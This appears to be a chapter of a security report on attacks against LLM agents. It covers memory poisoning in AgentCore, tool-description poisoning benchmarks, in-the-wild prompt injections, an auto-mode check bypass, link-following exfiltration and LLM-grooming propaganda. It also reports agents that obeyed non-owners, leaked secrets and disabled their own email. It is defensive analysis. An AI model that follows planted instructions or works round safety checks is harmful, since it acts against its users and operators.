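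The last part of the chain made the compromise persist after the stolen credentials expired, which would happen within hours. The default role could also change other agents' conversation histories and long-term memories. The researchers added memory entries that told those agents to fetch instructions from an address under the researchers' control before every answer. Direct control thus let the attacker use the input route again, this time against agents whose users had no contact with the attacker. Denying the role access to other agents' memories would have prevented the change, and stopping those agents from contacting unapproved addresses would have limited its effect.

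Zenity reported the credential problem to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. According to Zenity's timeline, as Cornelißen recounts it, AWS responded to the first report in February by requiring a stricter version of the credential service, which made the initial theft harder. In April it closed that report as "informative". The default role had not changed when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had narrowed it so that it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secrets store.

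AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability, and its spokesperson called what Zenity found "expected and documented behavior". The documentation partly supports this. AWS warns customers that any code or actor inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, and tells them to restrict the role's permissions carefully. But AWS did not follow this advice in the default role. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found that the default permissions let one compromised agent download the code of others across the account. Documenting the danger did not remove it for customers who kept the default settings, which AWS eventually changed.

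The demonstration is strong evidence that the chain worked, but it doesn't show how many companies were exposed. The researchers attacked an agent they had built for the purpose. A real attacker would have needed a public agent with a suitable tool, a model that would use the tool that way and a customer who had kept the default role. Zenity also sells products for securing agents, though AWS's later changes make it hard to dismiss the findings as marketing.

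### Output that returns as training data

Some of the text a manipulated model produces may become training data for a later model. An attacker who could exploit this would turn a temporary manipulation through inputs into a lasting change in the later model's weights, without access to the developer's datasets.

Part of this loop already happens by accident, when one model's output enters another's training data and changes its behaviour. In December 2023 Grok turned down a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had unintentionally collected some of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a closer parallel. Anthropic's researchers had earlier placed a Claude model in fictional scenarios to study whether it would deceive its developers, and had published about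 150,000 transcripts. Some of this material entered the training data for Opus 4, and an early version of the model sometimes treated the invented details as real.

The best evidence for a deliberate version concerns user feedback. Some services ask users to rate answers, and developers may use those ratings in preference training. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Almog Hilel and colleagues showed how a user could get a model to produce a false or insecure answer and then rate it highly. After training on the ratings, the model was more likely to give such answers to other people, even without the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news. The attack depends on the developer training on ratings from unknown users without catching the pattern, and outsiders seldom know how commercial developers filter this feedback.

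Developers also use models to write training data on purpose. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang et al., 2025) tested whether poison would spread this way. Ordinary poison mostly failed to pass from one model to the next, because developers' requests for new data rarely touched on the poisoned subject or contained the trigger. Poison designed to spread did pass between models. Subliminal learning gives some further reason for concern, but it requires two models with the same starting weights, so it is mainly a risk within one developer's family of models or among descendants of the same open model.

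Laboratory experiments therefore provide decent evidence for individual parts of the loop, and accidental cases show that model output does return to training data. No published case shows an attacker manipulating a deployed model, getting its output into a commercial developer's training data and changing the next model as planned.

### Which combinations attackers have used

Only the combination of an agent and publishing rights has a well-documented victim. The unauthorised Cline release certainly happened, and a prompt injection probably led to it. The Amazon Q change also reached real users, although its prompt apparently never ran. The AgentCore chain has no publicly known victim.

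Microsoft found that companies had tried to use an input to change later sessions by hiding memory instructions behind "summarise" buttons. Researchers have produced more damaging versions, in which a planted memory leaks conversations or a malicious message spreads from one assistant to another.

All the public evidence on input-activated backdoors, poisoned alignment data and manipulated output that returns in training comes from experiments. One explanation for the lack of known attacks is that attackers have faster options. Someone who can steal a publishing token has little reason to spend months trying to influence a model that may never carry the backdoor. Another is that these attacks would be much harder to detect. Cline could compare the altered release with the previous one file by file and find the single added instruction. A developer who compares two versions of a model will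 find billions of changed numbers, nearly all of them from ordinary training. The lack of known cases is decent evidence that such attacks are not common and profitable, but weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

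## Why tools, APIs and autonomy enlarge the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points where an adversary can influence it, plus the effects the adversary can cause from those points. A chatbot with no tools has a small attack surface, because its user supplies almost all the text it reads and the worst it can do is write something harmful. The Cline and AgentCore attacks had effects beyond harmful text because the agents could run commands, send web requests or use credentials. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, argues that their attack surface differs in kind from that of earlier LLM applications, because agents make decisions on their own, keep information between tasks and work directly with outside software.

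### More untrusted content comes in

Suppose the firm connects its email assistant to the web, the staff calendar and a team chat that includes suppliers. Anyone can publish a web page or send a calendar invitation, so the assistant's context can now include text from many more strangers. Connections to other companies' APIs add a less obvious risk. Dehghantanha lists the compromised outside service as a separate class of attacker, since an agent may keep trusting a customer database or a mail service after an intruder has taken it over.

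A tool also adds text to the model's context before the agent has used it, because the model needs a description of each tool to choose between them. With the Model Context Protocol, that description usually comes from whoever made the tool, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. Researchers call this tool description poisoning, but, like knowledge-base poisoning, it is an attack through inputs.

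Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested eight models on 32 cases of this attack. In each case, the agent received a harmless request, such as to summarise a document, while the description of one of its tools contained a malicious instruction. Scripts collected traces of damage, such as changed files, from the isolated test computer, and people checked them. Over five runs of each case, the attack's average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed the user's request more than 90% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Altering the description of one of the agent's existing tools succeeded more often (95.2%) than introducing a new malicious tool (82.8%).

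These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The agents also had tools in every test, so the benchmark measures how dangerous a poisoned description is, not how much riskier a model becomes when it gains tools.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same tasks and the same malicious text, changing only whether the text appeared in a tool's description or in the result the tool returned. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 8.8% of the time from a result and 74.6% from a description. Against GPT-4.1, it succeeded 54.9% of the time from a result and 6.8% from a description. For 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the ranking depended on where the text appeared.

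A developer who has tested an agent against hostile emails can't assume that it will resist hostile tool descriptions. For most models, though, the descriptions added little risk. The median increase over the risk measured from tool results alone was 1.4 percentage points. The average increase was 9.1 points, much of it due to two models.

### More consequential actions go out

A manipulated chatbot can mislead its user, but a manipulated agent can also act, and each new tool multiplies the possibilities. Suppose the expanded assistant reads five sources that outsiders can write to: email, attachments, web pages, calendar invitations and the team chat. It can also take eight consequential actions: send a message, forward one, delete one, accept a meeting, edit a document, share a file, save a note and open a web address. An instruction from any source could trigger any action, so the number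 of paths from source to action is

5 × 8 = 40

If the firm adds a tool that only acts, such as one that pays invoices, the number of paths rises from 40 to 5 × 9 = 45. A tool that only reads what outsiders write, such as a feed of customer reviews, would instead raise it to 6 × 8 = 48. A tool that both reads the reviews and posts public replies would raise it to 6 × 9 = 54, an increase of 14.

Each path is an opportunity for an attacker, but the number of paths doesn't measure risk. Accepting a meeting is usually less serious than sharing a file, and the firm may block some paths entirely. The count does show why a firm that reviews a new tool in isolation will miss many of the paths it adds. A payment tool that is safe when the assistant reads only what the finance director types might become dangerous if the assistant also reads email. Some actions also create new sources, such as when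 the assistant saves a note that it will read later.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, provides evidence that limiting the actions an agent can take makes attacks fail. It simulated an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. In each case, the agent had to complete the user's task using tools whose results contained an injection. Software then checked the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker had reached the goal.

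In its basic form, the main attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. One defence had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and then withheld the others. This reduced the success rate of even the strongest version of the attack to 7.5%, because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker needed to send or change something. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the available actions, since the model and the type of injection stayed the same. The defence could not help in 17% of cases, where the tools needed for the user's task, such as a payment tool for paying a bill, were also sufficient for the attack.

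AgentDojo's success rates are out of date, and so is its 2024 finding that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. That pattern arose partly because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Sakib and colleagues still used AgentDojo's tasks in 2026.

### The agent reads its own results in a loop

An agent reads the result of each tool call before it chooses the next step, so one request from its user can expose it to hostile text many times. If each exposure has a 1% chance of compromising the agent, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in 50 exposures is

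1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. An exposure here means that the agent reads an attacker's text, so 50 ordinary emails don't count, and neither does a hostile page that the agent never opens.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed an injection at different points in the loop of an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Out of 20 scenarios, the injection succeeded in 12 when it was in the first tool result, four when it was in the second and two when it was in the third. Success fell mainly because the agent often finished before reaching the injection, as it did in 13 of the 20 runs at each of the two later positions. With so few runs the exact rates mean little, but an agent that works for longer will probably read more of what attackers have planted.

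The figure of 39% depends on independence, which is rarely realistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker's technique works on this model at all, and that if it does, each exposure succeeds 10% of the time. The average chance per exposure is still 1%, but the chance of at least one compromise is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 0.10

If all 50 exposures succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one compromise is 1%. The expected number of compromises is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 in all three cases, so correlation makes a compromise less likely but more extensive when it happens. In the 10% example, a technique that works succeeds about five times in 50 exposures. Thousands of companies use the same few models, so a technique that works against one company's agent may work against many others in the same week.

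The largest public test of agents suggests that their failures are correlated across models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their operators' rules, in 44 simulated settings with 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer. One simple template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

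Repeated attempts increase the risk if the attacker can learn from them. A 1% success rate could mean that every attack works one time in 100, or that one attack in 100 works every time. In the second case, sending the same email 50 times would be little better than sending it once, but sending 50 different emails would give the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success. After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so for nearly all of them on most models. Those attacks had all worked before, so the figures apply only to attackers who already have a good collection.

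A defender can also learn from repeated attempts. If the firm notices an average of one in 20 failed attempts and shuts the attacker out the first time it notices one, the chance of a compromise in 50 independent attempts falls from 39% to about 16%.

In the competition, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap fits the view that third-party content is especially dangerous, though part of it may arise because participants chose their own methods and the two kinds of attack covered different mixes of tasks. All the agents had tools, so the competition can't show how much tools add to the risk.

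### The same model with and without tools

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of turning a model into an agent by comparing how a chatbot and a web-browsing agent built on the same model respond to harmful requests from users. The chatbot carried out none of the requests, while the agent followed 46.6%.

They then added and removed parts of the agent to find out why, and identified three causes. The agent's software put the user's goal in the system prompt, where safety training had not prepared the model to find a harmful request. It had the model produce one action at a time, and finding a text box or typing an address looks harmless by itself. It also gave the model a growing history of actions and web pages, which may have distracted it from the original request. The fake websites used in the test could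 also have contributed, if the model treated the harm as fictional.

Tools don't always help the attacker. *AJAR* (2026), which presents a framework for testing jailbreaks, compared the same attacks on a text-only model and a model with tools. Crescendo, a jailbreak that gradually steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject, succeeded 91% of the time without tools and 78% with them. The success rate of ActorAttack, which relies more on roles planned in advance, rose from 51% to 56% with tools. The suggested explanation is that tool calls interrupt a gradual story but can make a planned role seem more concrete.

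Both comparisons involve jailbreaks. The comparison is harder to make for indirect injection, because a model without tools seldom reads a stranger's text unless the user pastes it in. Most of the risk that tools add for indirect injection comes from exposing the model to such text, and this risk would exist even if tools had no effect on how easily a model follows malicious instructions.

### The agent acts with its owner's permissions

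In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it stored usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote the records. Hardy's compiler was the original confused deputy, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in the same group of attacks.

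If an injection makes the email assistant open the firm's contracts, the file server receives a valid request from an authorised account. Hardy's compiler could have checked whether the user had permission to write to the billing file. The assistant's software can't easily make an equivalent check, because it usually has no record of which words in the context led to which request, though some newer designs try to keep one.

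The possible damage depends on how much access the owner has delegated. In AgentCore, the default role also covered other agents, so one prompt could eventually affect them. An assistant that uses an employee's whole account can do anything the employee can, including things nobody would ask it to do.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to set up six agents with very broad permissions. Four ran the open model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had memory, email and a shared chat server, and each had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands freely and rewrite its standing instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

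The published account describes 11 cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret but did not reliably check that the secret was gone. Other attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help forge an email.

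One case proves that a failure can happen, but we can't tell how often it happens without a count of comparable attempts. The study also had no comparison group of agents with fewer tools or narrower permissions. The study is weaker evidence about autonomy than its set-up suggests, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and the scheduling functions often didn't work.

### Fewer steps pass a human

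In the original email assistant, an employee approved every message before it went out. Approving every step becomes impractical when an agent takes hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August the company replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. In October Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

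Anthropic's data suggest that people mostly don't read the requests carefully, so the change probably wouldn't remove a strong safeguard. Users approved 97% of the requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

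If these rates applied to the earlier calculation, human approval would reduce the chance of compromise per exposure from 1% to 0.86%, and the chance of at least one compromise in 50 exposures from 39% to 35%. The automated check would reduce them to 0.11% and about 5%. The automated check's real advantage is probably smaller. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. An attacker can also practise against an automated check, and any weakness in it affects every customer, whereas human reviewers make different mistakes.

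### Three dangerous conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced these causes to three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

The email assistant meets all three conditions. It searches a private mailbox, strangers write much of what it reads, and it sends messages. The employee's approval of outgoing mail covers the obvious way for data to leave, but there are others. A tool for reading web pages can also send data out. As Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Ayush Paul found such a route in Claude's web-reading tool in July 2026. The tool would not open an address that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages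 it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since closed this route.

Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. An injection can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode, but it has fewer ways to transmit data available to the model.

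The three conditions cover only data theft. An injection that makes the assistant delete a mailbox does not need a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to include such actions. It advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. Willison welcomed the wider third property in *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

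Meta uses an email assistant as its own example. Applied to the firm's, the rule allows three designs.

| Property removed | What the firm changes | What it gives up | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | Help with mail from new customers | Send an injection from an approved supplier's hijacked account |
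| Private data and sensitive systems | The assistant works in a separate account with no access to the mailbox or files | Most of its usefulness | Have it send spam or false statements from that account |
| Changes and outside communication | The assistant only reads and drafts, and the employee approves each message | Automatic replies | Put false information in a summary or draft |

The fraudster who wants a supplier's payment to go to the wrong bank account needs only the last of these. A false account number in a summary can cost the firm more than a stolen mailbox, and the assistant can deliver it without sending or changing anything. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, but counts it among the lower-consequence outcomes, a ranking that would be wrong for this firm.

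Willison also objected, in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, when an agent can do harm with those two alone. For example, customers might believe what the separate account in the table sends. The rule is easier to defend as a minimum for avoiding the worst results of prompt injection, which is how Meta's text presents it.

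Supervision is another weak point. The rule permits an agent with all three properties if a person approves its actions, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Memory also weakens the rule, which applies within one session, because a saved note can carry an attacker's text into the next.

### Whether a larger surface means more risk

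One could object that attack surface is the wrong thing to measure. Newer models resist many more attacks, and a firm can give an agent many tools with narrow permissions. A rough formula shows what has to hold for the objection to succeed. If an agent has n exposures, each succeeds with probability p, and an average success causes harm h, the expected harm is

n × p × h

Autonomy mostly raises the number of exposures (n), and powerful tools raise the average loss from a compromise (h). Better models lower the chance that each exposure leads to a compromise (p), and narrower permissions lower h. If p fell from 1% to 0.05% while n rose from 50 to 500, the chance of at least one compromise would fall from 39% to about 22%. But if the new tools included one that pays invoices, h could rise enough to outweigh that gain.

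There is good evidence that the chance of success has fallen for known types of attack. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated check on, and the average success rate was 0.09% with permission checks off. The attacks were new to those models but were not adapted to get past the automated check. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by Johann Rehberger that got past the check by leading the agent to run code from a downloaded archive. Rehberger put its success rate at 80%, which a low average over a set of other attacks does not rule out.

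Narrower permissions are the stronger half of the objection, because they don't depend on the model's judgement. If the assistant has no tool for sharing files, no prompt can make it share one. But narrower permissions also make an agent less useful, and they can't always block an attack, because in 17% of AgentDojo's cases the legitimate task requires the same tools the attacker needs. Users also tend to widen permissions when a narrow setting interrupts them. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

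## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests show what an attack can do to a system the researchers chose, so we need different evidence to learn whether anyone tries such attacks on other people's systems and whether they work there. Most of that evidence dates from 2026, and nearly all of it concerns attacks through inputs, because researchers can search public text for planted instructions.

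### Hidden instructions on websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as it stood in October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and then checked the matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, so the share of pages affected was

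9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

or one page in about 124,000. These pages belonged to only 285 sites, and the sites' own operators had placed about 80% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,300 or so through two search engines that index internet-connected servers, and sorted the whole collection by apparent purpose. An injection can have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
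|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections look like attempts by site owners to keep automated visitors away from their content. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then.

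Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections had any effect by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, which lacks the markup showing that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the experiment can't show what an agent would have done.

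The search could find only injections with familiar wording. It would have missed most injections that were in other languages, behind a login, or shown only to AI visitors. A competent attacker would probably use at least one of these methods, so the study is a better count of crude attempts than of dangerous ones.

In April 2026, Google published a similar scan of several monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its staff searched for known patterns, had Gemini classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, business promotion and instructions to keep AI crawlers out. They also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Attackers had not taken up the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

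The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of cases, so the increase could be a dozen pages or several thousand. It also did not report testing whether the injections worked, though it thought the file-deletion commands were unlikely to succeed.

### A three-dollar trap for coding agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a programming library. Hidden text told any AI agent working on a coding problem that it had to buy a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency, to fix an error. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text told models to rank the site as DeBank's official address. The attackers stuffed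 both sites with search keywords to attract agents.

The security firm built an agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and sent it to the first site, running it on 26 different models in turn. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the DeBank site, two models wrongly accepted the address as genuine, each in a different set-up. No model did so when the real site was available for comparison.

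No real money moved in these tests. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment could have come from a person rather than an agent. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. Victims might never notice such a small loss. Zscaler found real traps of this kind but did not say how many pages it had searched, so its findings don't show how common they are.

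### Hidden text in job applications

The best evidence from a working application concerns recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The study's detector looked for text that a computer could extract but a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, and then used a model to judge whether someone had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

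Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a lower bound because the detector may have missed cases, although manual checks suggest that about 14% of its alarms were false. They checked 100 of the CVs that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%.

Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden keywords, such as extra skills, with no instruction to a model. Applicants were already doing this in 2019 to fool ordinary keyword searches. Based on the proportions Zhang and colleagues report, about 140 of the CVs contained instructions, or one in 1,400. This is still far more common than injection on web pages, which makes sense because applicants have an obvious motive and a good idea of who will read the document.

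In the dataset that goes back further, the share of CVs with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect the share fell because applicants became more afraid of being caught. They did not set out to measure whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

### Injection tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July, reports that criminals were advertising injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the attacker's text without the user opening anything.

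Proofpoint saw advertisements for the tools and samples of their output. It did not report how many people had bought them or identify a victim, and it doubted that an agent would process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. It added that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research, and suggested that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. Proofpoint sells email security, so this admission runs against its own interest and deserves some weight.

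### Alibaba Cloud and the question of who is an adversary

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud was found to be sending prompt injections to its own customers' agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return errors. Some of the errors contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent, with requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the agent's model, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

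The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the responses came from Alibaba's servers. Alibaba then confirmed this and said that a high rate of requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use. It did not explain why the developer had also received the text after a single request. Alibaba promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. The developer's agent did not supply the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

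Alibaba presumably saw itself as the defender and the customer's agent as a possible attacker. It had a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, but it could have blocked the requests or asked the customer for the information. Instead it addressed the agent, which might have handed over the customer's data without the customer knowing. This was an attempted indirect prompt injection because the text was designed to make the agent act for Alibaba against its user's intent. A good motive doesn't change that, although it affects how much blame the company deserves.

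The same reasoning applies to the defensive injections on ordinary websites. A notice asking AI systems not to copy a page openly states the owner's wishes, and an agent's operator can decide to respect it. Google also found a page that lured agents to an endless stream of text, apparently to waste their resources. That is an availability attack even if the owner only wanted to be left alone. "Adversary" therefore describes a role in a particular interaction, so a company can be a trusted supplier in one request and an adversary in the next. A list of approved suppliers would not have protected the developer, because the agent was talking to the genuine service.

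### Poisoning before modern language models

For training data, the documented cases are few and old. Vassilev and colleagues list three in NIST's taxonomy:

- In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had taught it to post offensive messages. Some of those posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, which required no learning.
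- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in several attempts to mistrain its spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through.
- Attackers submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which caused that family to be misclassified.

All three systems kept learning from new material after their release, so the attackers could send them data and quickly see the result. Someone who poisons an LLM's training data rarely gets such quick feedback. These cases show that people will poison a system when it is easy and the result comes quickly, but they are weak evidence about LLMs.

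### Propaganda written for models

The strongest claim that someone is poisoning LLMs today concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, summarises the case. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. Investigators later found that it had published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to fill LLM training data than to reach human readers, a practice they called "LLM grooming". In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

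Other researchers got a much lower figure than NewsGuard's one third. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in 2025 and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often to warn that a claim was disputed. They concluded that the chatbots mostly cited these sites when few reliable sources covered the question. Part of the difference arises because NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network was known to have spread, and worded some prompts to invite a false answer. Its figure is therefore plausible for those prompts but a poor estimate for the questions people normally ask.

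Neither figure measures poisoned training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can read one of the network's articles seconds before it answers, which is an attack through inputs. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests that retrieval caused at least some of the problem. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) describes two earlier audits, in October 2023 and May 2024, that put 28 questions about Russian disinformation to three chatbots. All three were connected to search engines, and one switched models between the audits. A changed answer could therefore come from the model, the search engine or the web itself.

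Researchers could run better tests by asking the same questions with web search switched off, or by using a false story that first appeared after the model's training data was collected. A model that repeats such a story must have retrieved it. The most convincing test would compare two models, one trained with the network's articles and one without, but only a developer can afford that at full scale.

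A rough calculation suggests why the effect of training might be small. If the 3.6 million articles average 500 tokens, they contain 1.8 billion tokens. In a training set of 11 trillion tokens, their share would be

1.8 billion ÷ 11 trillion ≈ 0.016%

Graf and colleagues' experiments with slanted text used 0.1%, about six times as much, and most of the slant disappeared after clean fine-tuning. Developers also remove duplicates, and many of the network's articles are copies or translations. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't easily apply here, because that backdoor's trigger was absent from the clean data, whereas the web contains a lot of other writing about the war in Ukraine.

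The articles could have more effect on obscure subjects and in languages with less text online. They may also reach training data through more respectable sites. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, cites a March 2025 investigation that found links to the network on Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. The developers of TildeOpen filtered the network's sites out of their training data. This was an easy and sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that the articles had changed any model.

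There is good evidence that the network publishes on a huge scale and that chatbots sometimes repeat its stories. The evidence that it set out to influence models is circumstantial, since the articles could also be meant to improve search rankings or impress its funders. No public evidence shows that the network has changed a commercial model's weights.

### Malicious toolsets for agents

Individual cases of direct control are known, such as the Grok edit and the Binance theft, but there are almost no measurements. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security firm ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for AI agents in public repositories. Anyone who installs a malicious toolset gives a stranger some control over the agent. But the rise in uploads doesn't show that there were more victims, and some of the "suspicious"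 toolsets may just be badly made.

### Why the evidence is uneven

People can read instructions planted on a public page, and archives preserve them. Poisoned training data is harder to detect because it may look like ordinary writing and leaves nothing readable in the finished model. Outsiders also cannot see the many injections that arrive in private mailboxes and company files.

Victims may not realise they were attacked, because an agent that follows an injection often uses its normal permissions and leaves normal-looking logs. Those who do realise have reasons to keep quiet. The companies in the best-known cases could hardly have hidden them, because Grok's replies were public, Cline's users received the unauthorised release, and Binance lost billions. A smaller incident, such as a small firm paying one false invoice, would not make the news.

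Security vendors produce much of the remaining evidence, and they look for the attacks that their products detect. Zscaler's article ends with the name its own platform uses to flag such pages. This commercial interest affects which attacks get counted and how companies describe them, though it doesn't make Zscaler's findings false. Zscaler wrote that its sandbox tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", but it had measured only what its own agent did.

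The number of attacks found also depends heavily on the detector. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. One detector would have flagged about 9,700 of the CVs and another about 12.

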